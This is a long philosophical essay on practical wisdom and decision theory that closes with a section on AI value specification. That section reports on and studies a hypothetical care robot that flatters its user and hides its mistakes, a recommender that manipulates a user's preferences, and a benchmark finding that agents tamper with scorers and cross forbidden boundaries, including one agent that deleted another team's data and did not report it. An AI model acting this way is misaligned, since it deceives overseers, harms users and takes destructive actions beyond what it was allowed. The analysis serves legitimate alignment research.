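Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, as when they keep putting off a task. The daughter's values might change without any such lapse. Suppose that if she goes abroad, she will gradually come to value a year of care at 8 instead of 12, and that if she stays, she will come to value it at 15. The gain from the post is 100 throughout:

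| Whose values | Eight years of care | Gain from the post |
|---|---|---|
| Hers now | 96 | 100 |
| Hers after going | 64 | 100 |
| Hers after staying | 120 | 100 |

Her present values slightly favour going. Whether she goes or stays, she will later be equally sure that she was right. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-reinforcing. Other choices are self-frustrating. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a novelist who knows that writing her book will raise her standards beyond what the book can meet. She will regret her decision whether or not she writes it.

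Bratman's test of regret cannot help the daughter, because she will regret neither choice. More information will not help her much either. When she did not know whether a year of care was worth 10 or 15, finding out was worth up to 10 to her. Now she knows all three figures and when she will hold each, but she still has to decide which to use. A trial would not be neutral, since three months with her father might start to move her towards 15, and three months abroad towards 8.

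For the same reason, later approval is weak evidence. Nudges steer people's choices without forcing them, and Pettigrew discusses a test on which a nudge is legitimate if people endorse it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had objected that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

Information would help if one of the changes were a case of learning. Suppose staying would show the daughter what caring for her father had been worth all along. She should then use 15 now, because it makes no sense to keep an estimate she knows better evidence will raise, and staying wins by 120 to 100. But perhaps she would value care more only because people grow fond of whatever they do every day. Similarly, the fall to 8 might be a discovery that guilt had inflated her estimate, or it might happen only because distance weakens affection. She cannot learn which changes are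 discoveries from even an accurate forecast of her values.

### Experiences nobody can preview

Paul argues that people often cannot even make the forecast. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she examines the common advice to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like.

1. Having a child of one's own is a new kind of experience, and a person cannot know what it will be like for her until she has it.
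2. So she cannot work out how good it would be by imagining it.
3. If she chooses on the basis of what she imagines, her choice is not rational, whether she has the child or remains childless.

Such an experience may also change what matters most to her. According to Villiger, Paul's main argument in *Transformative Experience* is that new experiences can transform people both by teaching them what they could not otherwise learn and by radically changing their point of view.

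The two kinds of change need different replies. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, points out that new experiences resemble old ones, so people have partial knowledge of them. This is often enough to assign reasonable probabilities to how desirable they would find the new experience. The daughter is not simply guessing, because she has spent a fortnight in her father's house and could talk to people who have nursed a parent. This is a good answer to the problem of ignorance, but it doesn't solve the other problem. Bykvist describes that problem as which self a future parent should consult, the career-driven person she is or the family-oriented person she expects to become. Better forecasts can clarify how the two disagree, but they can't settle which one she should consult.

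Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the same difficulty earlier. In *Big Decisions*, she compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. She thinks decision theory likewise applies only to ordinary, middle-sized decisions. She calls a big decision that transforms the person who makes it "opting", and contrasts it with converting and drifting. If she is right, the optimisation model fails where people most want a wise friend's advice. But physicists found a theory for the very large that matches Newton's for ordinary objects. Pettigrew hopes to do something similar for decision theory, and his theory gives the standard answer to ordinary decisions such as whether to take an umbrella.

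### Growing into a value

Callard's *Aspiration* questions the idea that people transform themselves in one decision. As Thomason's review of the book puts her point, future parents do not step off a cliff. They daydream, spend time with children, hesitate and try again, and the moment when they say "let's go for it" is one part of a longer change. Callard calls this process aspiration. An aspirant is learning to value something that she does not yet fully appreciate. For example, a student might take a music class because she wants to care more about music. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which she knows are imperfect versions of the reasons she hopes to have later.

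The daughter might stay because, although her father's long stories bore her, she suspects that she is missing something and would like to become someone who enjoys them. An optimiser has trouble representing this reason. If she already believes that care is worth 15, her score for it should be 15 today, which leaves her nothing to learn in the model. But she can believe that an evening with him is worth more than it seems and still be unable to see what is good about it. She is trying to gain that understanding. The same kind of understanding separated the two people on the beach who both refused to swim for five dollars.

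A critical review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that Callard's aspirants have no actual desire for what they pursue, only intellectual respect for it. The objection has some force, since it would be odd for a daughter who felt nothing for her father's company to try to learn to love it. Most aspirants probably already have a little of the desire and want more. Another difficulty is that people can aspire to bad values. A cult recruit, like the daughter, may sense that he does not yet appreciate what older members see. Callard explains how someone can act reasonably before she fully grasps a value, but the daughter still has to judge whether this value is worth acquiring.

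### A person as a group

Pettigrew wrote his book after more than ten years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person think of her past, present and future selves as a group, with her present self deciding for all of them.

1. She lists the ways her life might go, including how her values would change in each.
2. She judges how likely each is, using her present beliefs, which already take account of what she learned in the past.
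3. For each possible life, she asks how good it is by the values of each self who would live it, and takes a weighted average. The weights add up to 1.
4. She chooses the option with the highest average, allowing for the probabilities.

In symbols, she maximises

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ(a)

Here s is a possible life, P(s | a) is its probability if she chooses a, Uₛᵢ(a) is how good that life is by the values of self i, and αₛᵢ is that self's weight.

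Suppose the daughter ignores her past selves and gives her later self a weight of w and her present self a weight of 1 − w. Going is worth 100 to her now and 100 to the woman who has gone, so it scores 100. Staying is worth 96 to her now and 120 to the woman who has stayed, so it scores 96 + 24w. She should therefore stay if w is more than one sixth. The figure of 8 does not enter the calculation, because it is the value the woman abroad would place on a life she did not choose.

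Pettigrew uses an example about taste to defend leaving that figure out. Pill A makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes him hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. He can have pill A followed by sorbet, or pill B followed by ice cream. Whichever pill he takes, he will prefer ice cream to sorbet, but he should choose pill A because he will love the sorbet and would hate the ice cream. "I'll be glad I did it" is therefore a poor argument, because it judges both lives by the values of one later self. The diner should judge each life by the values he would have while living it. The argument also ignores what he wants now.

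The average only makes sense if the selves share a scale. Pettigrew compares averaging without one to averaging northern temperatures in Celsius with southern ones in Fahrenheit. In the daughter's case, both plans include 150 for work of the kind she does at home, so staying totals 246 by her present values and 270 by her later ones, against 250 for going. But instead of making her value care more, staying might leave her valuing a year of it at 12 and make her value all work a fifth less. Her later choices would be exactly the same, because 12 is to 8 as 15 is to 10. Yet staying would total only 216 by her later values, and going would win whatever weight her later self had. She has to judge whether she would be gaining a love of caring or losing an interest in work, and she couldn't work that out from any record of her choices.

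The answer can also depend on how finely the daughter describes the possibilities. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both score at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura would score a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent sure that the film is a biography. Noni's scores are reversed, and she is 75 per cent sure that it is a drama. Going therefore has an expected score of 1 for each of them. But if they first average their scores for each kind of film, both kinds score −1, so they should stay at home. The same conflict can arise within one person whose selves disagree. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the possibilities in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about, which requires the daughter to know a good deal about her future selves.

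### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew denies that a person must give her past, present and future selves equal weight. Suppose she can either fight oppression in her society or learn to approve of it. Her past and present selves score the oppressive society at 2, and every self who keeps her values scores the reformed one at 4. If learning to approve would lead her future self to score the oppressive society at 9, its average is 4.33, while the reformed society's is 4. Equal weighting then implies that she should learn to approve of the oppression even though she could have reduced it, which Pettigrew finds intolerable.

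He suggests instead that a person may follow Parfit and give more weight to selves with whom she is more closely connected, including those who share her values. He also gives weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit her now. Suppose the daughter gives her later self a weight of 0.2 and her present self 0.8. Staying then scores 100.8, which is higher than going. But suppose she studied every evening in her twenties to qualify for such a post, and at that age would have scored a year of care at only 5. She might then transfer 0.2 of her present self's weight to that younger self. Staying would fall to 89.6, and she should go.

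Giving more weight to similar values helps keep people from abandoning their convictions too easily, but it also preserves bad convictions. The more a change would improve someone, the less her improved self would count. Brink found much the same problem with the addict who reforms.

Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares two pension savers. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money now. Fernanda prefers the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. If the weight given to each present or future self depends on how close its values are to her present ones, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her later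 self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can allow this, but only because it imposes hardly any rational limits on the weights, so the advice comes from whatever determines the weights.

Pettigrew agrees that there are few such limits. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes the obligation to consider one's other selves as "something akin to a moral duty". He also thinks that decision theorists should do more to help people form the attitudes that go into a decision, instead of taking them as given. His framework does give the daughter some help. Instead of choosing between 12 and 15, she only has to decide whether the woman she would become by staying deserves more than a sixth of the weight, and she might be confident of that without having an exact figure in mind.

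The weights will also shift as she ages, because each year a different self is the present one. Her preferences may then change in ways a trader could exploit, as Alice's did. Pettigrew denies that this makes her irrational, because no fixed set of preferences would serve both her earlier and her later self better in every choice they might face. But if he is right, a person can maximise at every moment without maximising any single quantity over her life.

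A wise person could therefore satisfy the optimisation model's formula, but so could a foolish one, by choosing foolish weights. To set her weights well, the daughter has to judge whether staying would teach her something about her father or merely accustom her to a smaller life. That judgment is a large part of the wisdom the model was meant to explain. Burri recommends Pettigrew's book even to readers who want practical guidance, because she believes no work in decision theory can do much better.

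## Acting when consequences cannot be foreseen or calculated

Whatever weight the daughter gives to her later selves, she also needs to know what would happen if she went and if she stayed. Many effects of her choice depend on facts she can't find out. Even if she knew those facts, she couldn't calculate every effect, just as a chess player who can see every piece and knows every rule can't work through all the ways the game might go.

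### Remote effects

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman gave the best-known argument from ignorance. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard destroys a village but on a whim spares a pregnant woman, Angie. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's act of mercy was a catastrophe if we judge it by all its consequences.

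Lenman thinks cases where consequences cannot be foreseen are normal, because an act that changes who is born also changes everything those people and their descendants do. Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness* that even trivial acts can change who is born. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others, until a couple somewhere conceives a different child than they otherwise would have.

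The effects anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people hardly ever know whether they are acting rightly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out Lenman's objection that consequentialism would then require us to be unsure whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, when in fact we are sure that he did.

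Greaves argues that the number of people whose identities an act affects is likely to grow with each generation, against the hope of some philosophers that effects fade with time. Others have hoped that good and bad remote effects cancel out, but random effects rarely add up to nearly zero. Suppose the daughter's choice has 10,000 independent remote effects, each as likely to add 4 to the value of going as to subtract 4. Their typical total grows with the square root of their number, so it will be around 400 in one direction or the other. Going is ahead by 4 on the effects she can foresee, but the chance that it will turn out better overall is only about 50.4 per cent.

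She can still choose sensibly because each of the 10,000 effects is as likely to be good as bad. Together they add nothing to the expected value of either option, so going remains ahead by 4 on average. Greaves calls this "simple cluelessness" and considers it harmless. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does.

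This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it produces contradictions when applied without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book with a plain cover from a shelf. The chance that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs restrictions, but that people who gave it up entirely would have no grounds for trusting medical trials. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that the principle has no independent defence, but argues that all practical reasoning would collapse without it.

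### When the unknown effects do not cancel

Greaves finds cases of complex cluelessness more troubling. In these, a person has some reason to expect one act to have better remote effects, some reason to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Evaluators mostly count the deaths of young children that it prevents, but saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, which may matter more. The arguments that a larger population would be good and the arguments that it would be bad are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

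Suppose the daughter's post involves running clinics for a foreign charity. Over several decades the clinics might make the region more prosperous, or they might allow its government to neglect its own hospitals. Depending on which reasonable probabilities she uses, the expected value of these effects could be anywhere from −50 to 50. The expected value of going could then be anywhere from 46 below that of staying to 54 above it.

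She could settle on one set of probabilities and maximise, which Greaves allows may be the right response. Or she could keep every reasonable set, as the modeller did with the figures for a year of care. The liberal rule forbids an option only if some alternative beats it on every set, so it permits both going and staying. A restrictive rule forbids an option if some alternative beats it on even one set, so it permits neither. Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds that the liberal rule conflicts with many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Herlitz (2019), in *Cluelessness and rational choice*, concludes that effective altruists' principles can only partly determine what they ought to do.

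Complex cluelessness may also be common in everyday life. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) consider someone deciding when to get up. She has some reason to think that getting up early would help her get more done, and some reason to think that her work might influence later generations. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all such considerations balanced exactly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

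Shiller argues that if many events are genuinely a matter of chance, Lenman exaggerates how far effects spread. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a pack and then shuffles it fairly, the card's starting position makes no difference to what comes up. Similarly, so many chance events may have occurred in the generations between Angie and Hitler that someone like him was about as likely to appear whatever Richard did.

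But this helps only if people may ignore tiny changes in probability. Shiller does not count a change of 10⁻²⁰ in the chance of a genocide as a massive effect. Thorstad and Mogensen cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by the same amount would be worth 10²⁰ lives. They doubt that people can simply ignore small probabilities, because nobody knows where the cut-off should be or which side of it an everyday choice falls on.

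### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave decision theory one of its most influential forms. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he imagined a person who makes only one decision in her whole life, which is how to live. She would consider every possible policy in full detail and choose one. Savage associated this ideal with the proverb "Look before you leap", but said that taking it to its logical extreme would be "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

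People therefore have to apply the theory to "small worlds", simplified situations with few possibilities. In one of Savage's examples, a man finds five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth beside it that may be rotten. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three acts have six possible outcomes, which he can easily compare.

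But someone has to decide what to leave out. Savage could not state criteria for this, and thought it might be a matter of "judgment and experience". This is awkward for the optimisation model, which was supposed to explain judgment and experience.

He also showed that a model of a small world can pass every test of consistency and still be wrong. Suppose the daughter thinks that her employer is equally likely to expand or contract. The post will be worth 30 more than staying if the employer expands, and 10 more if it contracts. One contract would give her the post only if the employer expands, and another only if it contracts. The first adds 15 on average and the second adds 5. A modeller who treats "the post" as a single prize of fixed value would conclude that she thinks expansion three times as likely as contraction. Savage thought that such models would seldom mislead anyone, but could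 not find a practical test to detect them.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that many of Savage's modern followers apply his theory to every choice, although Savage restricted it to small worlds. This is a fair complaint about using the theory as a procedure for making choices, but the best policy for a whole life might still be the standard for judging them.

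### Too many plans

Finding that policy would be very hard even for someone who knew all the facts. Suppose the daughter can work at home, work abroad or take leave each month for 25 years. Three options in each of 300 months make 3³⁰⁰ plans, or about 10¹⁴³. A computer that had checked a billion billion plans a second since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10³⁶.

Dynamic programming, which works backwards using the Bellman equation, avoids listing the plans. If two plans bring her to the same state in the same month, her possible futures from then on are identical, so the computer needs to solve that part only once. If 1,000 states were enough to describe her situation in any month, the computer would need to score only 900,000 combinations of month, state and action.

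A thousand states describe very little. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether her father can manage the stairs, produce 1,024 combinations. Forty produce more than a trillion, and 300 produce about 10⁹⁰. Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

When there are too many possible consequences to calculate, programmers can often approximate. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, learned which moves were worth considering and how promising a position was, so it only had to search a small fraction of the possible continuations. But its programmers knew in advance that every position would be an arrangement of stones on a board of 361 points.

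The daughter cannot list her states like that. Before the fortnight in her father's house, she would not have included a variable for whether he ran his own kitchen. She could add a state called "something I haven't thought of", but she would not know how likely it was, what she could do in it or how good it would be. With more computing power she could use a longer list of states, but she still would not know what belonged on it.

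### Living by habits and rules

The optimiser's main reply, which relies on Bales's distinction, is that long-run value is the standard for a wise choice, not the procedure for making one. In Peter Railton's 1984 example, Juan accepts the standard but flies to see his unhappy wife, although the fare might do more good if given to charity. Railton accepts that the trip may be wrong by the standard of best consequences. But if Juan were cold enough not to go, he would probably do less good over his life. He therefore has reason to keep his affections and habits, as long as he would change them if they stopped serving the standard.

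Simple rules may also work better than calculation. A familiar defence of them, suggested by Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, is that people have limited time and attention and must accept some loss of accuracy. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, question whether simple rules have to be less accurate. A rule that ignores information may be consistently wrong, which statisticians call bias, but a method that uses all the information may be right on average and still give very different results from one small sample to another, which they call variance.

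Suppose a doctor wants to predict how long the daughter's father will live, and the average for patients just like him is eight years. A crude rule says that men of his age live another ten years. The doctor could instead average the records of similar patients, whose survival times have a standard deviation of six years:

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The crude rule | 4 |
| The average of 4 similar patients | 9 |
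| The average of 36 similar patients | 1 |

The doctor does better to ignore the records and use the rule when she has only four, but to use the records when she has 36. The better method therefore depends on the situation, and researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development call this match between a mental strategy and its environment "ecological rationality". Karlan (2020) adds that ideally rational advisers would tell us to use simple rules, because we reason less accurately when we try to follow ideal ones.

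A defender of optimisation could reply that the doctor should combine the two methods. If she gave the four records 30 per cent of the weight and the rule 70 per cent, her average squared error would fall to about 2.8. But she could find those weights only if she knew how far wrong the rule was likely to be. Brighton (2020) thinks that when nobody can quantify the uncertainty in this way, we should stop asking which method is optimal and ask which predicts best.

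Thorstad and Mogensen apply the same approach to cluelessness. They argue that it is often rational to use rules that simplify or ignore information about the distant future, because such rules lead to effective decisions without demanding too much of people. Gathering more evidence is not a general solution, since it takes effort and has unknown remote effects of its own.

*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why rules that work on a familiar scale should also work over thousands of years. According to the MIT notes, Lenman had raised a similar problem, arguing that choosing a procedure for its long-run results requires knowledge we lack. Shiller mentions a reply by Joanna Burch-Brown, who thinks we can know the typical consequences of a type of act even if we cannot know those of a single act. This is plausible for kindness or honesty over several decades, but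 we have far less evidence about their effects over a thousand years.

### Answers distilled from long experience

Anyone who models practical wisdom as optimisation also needs to explain how wise people acquired good habits without calculating. One possible explanation is amortised optimisation, an idea from computer science. A direct optimiser searches through the options when a problem arises, whereas an amortised optimiser has already used many past cases to learn a quick way of getting from a situation to an answer. An experienced nurse who knows at a glance that a patient is about to get worse may be using what she learned from thousands of earlier patients.

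Other people may also have done the earlier work. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes Amazonian communities that spend days scraping, washing and cooking bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. A clever visitor might notice that boiling removes the bitter taste and decide that the other steps are unnecessary. If he skipped them, he would feel well at first but could slowly poison himself over several years. People who follow the tradition may not be able to say why it works, but it protects them from a danger that none of them could easily have discovered alone.

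This explains why wisdom takes time to gain, why wise people often cannot explain their advice and why Aristotle recommended listening to them anyway, all of which a calculating model leaves out. It also preserves much of the claim that wisdom is long-horizon optimisation, because generations of trial and error can respond to effects that appear only after decades.

But a tradition is useful only while the conditions that produced it last, and it may have survived for reasons unrelated to the good of the person following it. Suppose the daughter grew up hearing that an unmarried daughter belongs with her parents. This rule may have lasted because families who followed it looked after one another better, or because it suited fathers and brothers, who had more say. An inherited rule reflects the objectives of the people who shaped it, so she still has to ask whose interests it served.

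### Whether the standard explains what wise people know

A golfer can get good without calculating forces, by seeing where her shots land. People can likewise learn from seeing how their advice affects a marriage or a child. But nobody sees how an act turns out after a thousand years, so if the standard is the best total consequences over all time, wise people have had no chance to learn to meet it.

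People also credit others with wisdom without waiting to see the remote effects of their actions. Angie's neighbours could have seen that sparing her was better than killing her, and Hitler's birth two thousand years later would not show that they had judged badly.

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a defence of consequentialism that shares its title with Lenman's paper, argues that we have to settle what fundamentally matters before asking whether we can reliably track it. *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey, 2012) compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. We do not stop believing in that world just because we can't rule out an illusion.

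These replies may protect a theory of what makes acts right, but an account of practical wisdom has to explain why some people judge better than others. The philosopher Mason uses a chess example to show that a normative theory should not tell people to do what is merely possible. A beginner could beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov in the sense that some series of legal moves would do it, but she still lacks the ability to beat him. The existence of those moves also does not help explain why her neighbour plays better than she does.

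The optimiser can improve the standard by judging acts by their expected consequences, given the evidence a person has. The 10,000 random effects then make no difference, and wise people can learn which acts tend to go well. But in the clinics case, the daughter's evidence does not support a single expected value. The model is therefore most convincing over a horizon of years or decades, where people can learn from results, and much less convincing over all time.

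### Defining wisdom by what optimisation cannot do

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, start from the limits of optimisation. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are problems that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot handle. They name seven sources of intractability, and more computing power would help with some of them much more than with others:

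| Source | What makes the problem hard | What more computing power could do |
|---|---|---|
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best option would take too many resources | Solve larger problems |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start have large effects | Extend forecasts a little, if measurements also improve |
| Nonstationary | The process behind events keeps changing | Detect regular patterns of change |
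| Out of distribution | The situation is far beyond past experience | Help to build more general models |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | Suggest more outcomes, without showing that the list is complete |
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | Show what each option involves, without supplying a scale |
| Transformative | The outcome would change the person's preferences | Predict the change, without saying which preferences should count |

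According to Johnson and colleagues, people manage such problems with two kinds of strategies. Object-level strategies are ways of working out what to do, such as rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might develop, and formal methods like medical risk scores. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". People therefore also need metacognitive strategies for finding the information that object-level strategies require, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking that the result makes sense.

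Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. She realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms, and asks a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. She considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes her colleague's knowledge less relevant, then accepts the colleague's view. She needed more than her medical knowledge to recognise when to stop relying on it.

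Computers can do some of this management too. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes an algorithm that searches for good rules of thumb by estimating how much each further piece of information is worth. The researchers tested its predictions on more than 2,300 people. Choosing a strategy is therefore also an optimisation problem in a task with known options and payoffs.

The definition implies that fewer situations call for wisdom as optimisation improves. This seems right for Daphne. If a program could reliably combine the patient's full history with everything cardiologists know, her decision to consult a colleague would no longer be especially wise. But chess also has too many possible continuations to calculate, and few people thought of playing it well as wisdom, even before computers overtook human players. Better computation helps most where the goal is already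 clear, and wisdom has usually meant more than skill at reaching a clear goal.

The definition also leaves out wisdom in easy cases. A man writes a furious letter to his brother, puts it in a drawer overnight and burns it in the morning. He needs no sophisticated forecast to know that posting it would have started a quarrel, and a foolish man could predict the same thing and post the letter anyway.

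Another of their examples is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have caused the defeat. This is an excellent way to plan a campaign, but Ron could do it equally well for a candidate who would ruin the country, so Aristotle would call him clever rather than wise. Johnson and colleagues accept that wisdom involves more than managing strategies, and that most theories also include concern for others. They suggest that working for the common good may often be the most effective policy even for a selfish person, because he has to deal with the same people again and protect his reputation. However, these reasons don't apply to a swindler who is leaving town tomorrow.

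## Giving the objective to a machine

The daughter changed her idea of what looking after her father meant once she saw that he was unhappy without his kitchen. Suppose she had instead sent a care robot with the objective of doing as many of his household tasks as possible. Its sensors might have detected his unhappiness, but the robot would have gone on cooking because his mood was not part of its objective.

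Value specification means stating an objective for a machine so that maximising it produces what people have reason to want. A person who states her own aim badly often comes to little harm, because she still has the concerns that led her to state it. A machine that has only the statement may pursue it as written.

### Whether a longer horizon helps

If wisdom were mostly looking far ahead, a machine with a slightly wrong objective should do better as its horizon grows. We can calculate a limit on how much such a machine can lose if the stated reward is never more than e away from the true reward at any step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step.

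1. The stated total for any policy is then wrong by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which comes to e/(1 − γ).
2. The machine picks the policy with the highest stated total. At worst, that total is too high by e/(1 − γ), and the total for the truly best policy is too low by the same amount.
3. The machine therefore loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy.

If e is 0.5, the loss is at most 10 when γ is 0.9 and at most 100 when γ is 0.99. The total at stake also grows with γ. If the best policy earns 10 a step, it is worth 100 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.99. The machine loses at most a tenth of that value either way, so the larger loss is not an argument against long horizons.

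A longer horizon does change which strategies earn the most reward. Suppose the father rates the robot every week, and the rating is its reward. Flattering him and hiding its mistakes would raise every later rating by 1 without improving his care, but would take time from the robot's work and lower the current rating by 5. The later gains are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 5 only if γ is above 5/6. The gains are worth 4 when γ is 0.8, so the robot does the housework, but they are worth 9 when γ is 0.9, so it flatters him.

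The bound is also little help when real successes are rare. Suppose a machine manages a family's savings. A holiday is worth 100 to the family and takes 100 weeks to save for, so the best policy earns an average of 1 a week. Knowing that savings are useful, the designer adds a reward of 5 for every week a full account stays untouched. A machine that counted only the current week would book the holiday as soon as it could, since 100 is more than 5. But once the discount factor is above about 0.95, the machine scores more by keeping the account full for ever. The bound allows this because an error of 5 a week permits a loss of up to 10 a week, and the best policy earns only 1.

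*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses cases with this structure. In its main example, even a small reward for a means leads a long-run optimiser to stay at the means instead of going on to the end, and more foresight makes this worse. People have long called this failing miserliness.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an early model of incomplete objectives. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Each state has a score for each of the four, and its true value is the sum of those scores. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100.

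Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and variety and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18, and no score can fall below 0. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because well-being is very hard to measure. As the system shifts effort towards these two, the total can rise to 20, when all four scores are 5, but then it falls. When the system finishes, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, variety and well-being are 0, and the total is about 14. Designers who checked the results early would have seen a real improvement and concluded that the objective was sound.

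Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits something people value will eventually make them worse off, with no limit to how much. Roughly, the conditions are that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted good can fall very low. The result concerns how long the machine keeps optimising, not how far ahead it looks, and a better algorithm does not prevent the harm.

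They also describe a remedy in which a person replaces the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the things that matter most to her in the current state of the world. This produces steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than she can react. If the machine can also leave everything she has not named untouched, a version of the method reaches the best possible state. The daughter did something similar, but she was still finding out how much each good mattered, while the person in the model already knows this exactly for every state.

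*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the same model to machines whose objective includes everything people care about, and finds conditions under which the results can still be catastrophic. In one example, the stated objective gives its highest score to the state people like least. Weak optimisation of that objective has mixed results, but strong optimisation almost certainly leads to that state.

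*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty objectives into those that weight the right goods wrongly, those that measure a good wrongly, and those that count a good over too small a range. The daughter's model could fail in each of these ways. A year of care might not be worth 12, the number of meals she cooks might be a poor measure of care, or she might count only the next eight years. A longer horizon would correct only the last mistake.

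### Preferences that a machine can change

The robot that flattered the father changed his ratings, and a system that deals with people for long enough may also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds such changes to the Markov decision process. In its main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. The total is zero over two steps, but over any longer horizon the system's best policy is to convert him.

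They prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change permanently from one set to another. If the new preferences allow a higher average score than the old ones, the optimal policy over a long enough horizon is to change the person's preferences.

In their clickbait example, by contrast, a longer horizon prevents harm. A misleading headline wins a click today, but users who feel cheated trust the system less and click less later. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. This is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. Looking further ahead therefore helps when the harm eventually lowers the score, but not when the harm is a change in how the person scores things.

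Designers could avoid rewarding such changes by deciding in advance whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so:

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| The person at the end | It pays even more, because her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The machine may hold her to preferences she would have outgrown |
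| The person she would have become without the machine | The machine cannot help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on changing how her preferences develop | Often the machine may do nothing at all |
| The person at the next step only | The machine overlooks later costs, as with clickbait |
| A version of her that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which version that is |
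| Every version she could become, each of which must prefer the machine's policy to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Judging by the person's starting preferences does not even prevent unwanted change. Derek, a character adapted from an example of Parfit's, longs to be a poet. A machine that served this ambition would encourage him to become one and keep him at it, even though he would dislike every day of being one.

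Pettigrew largely left each person to decide how much weight her future selves deserve. A machine makes that decision harder, because it can help determine which future self she becomes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best policy will work for changing preferences. They are cautiously hopeful, because people generally help one another acceptably without such a definition. But the ability to help in this way is a large part of practical wisdom, so their hope does not depend on the optimisation model.

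### How often current systems cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer would not want. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

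| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
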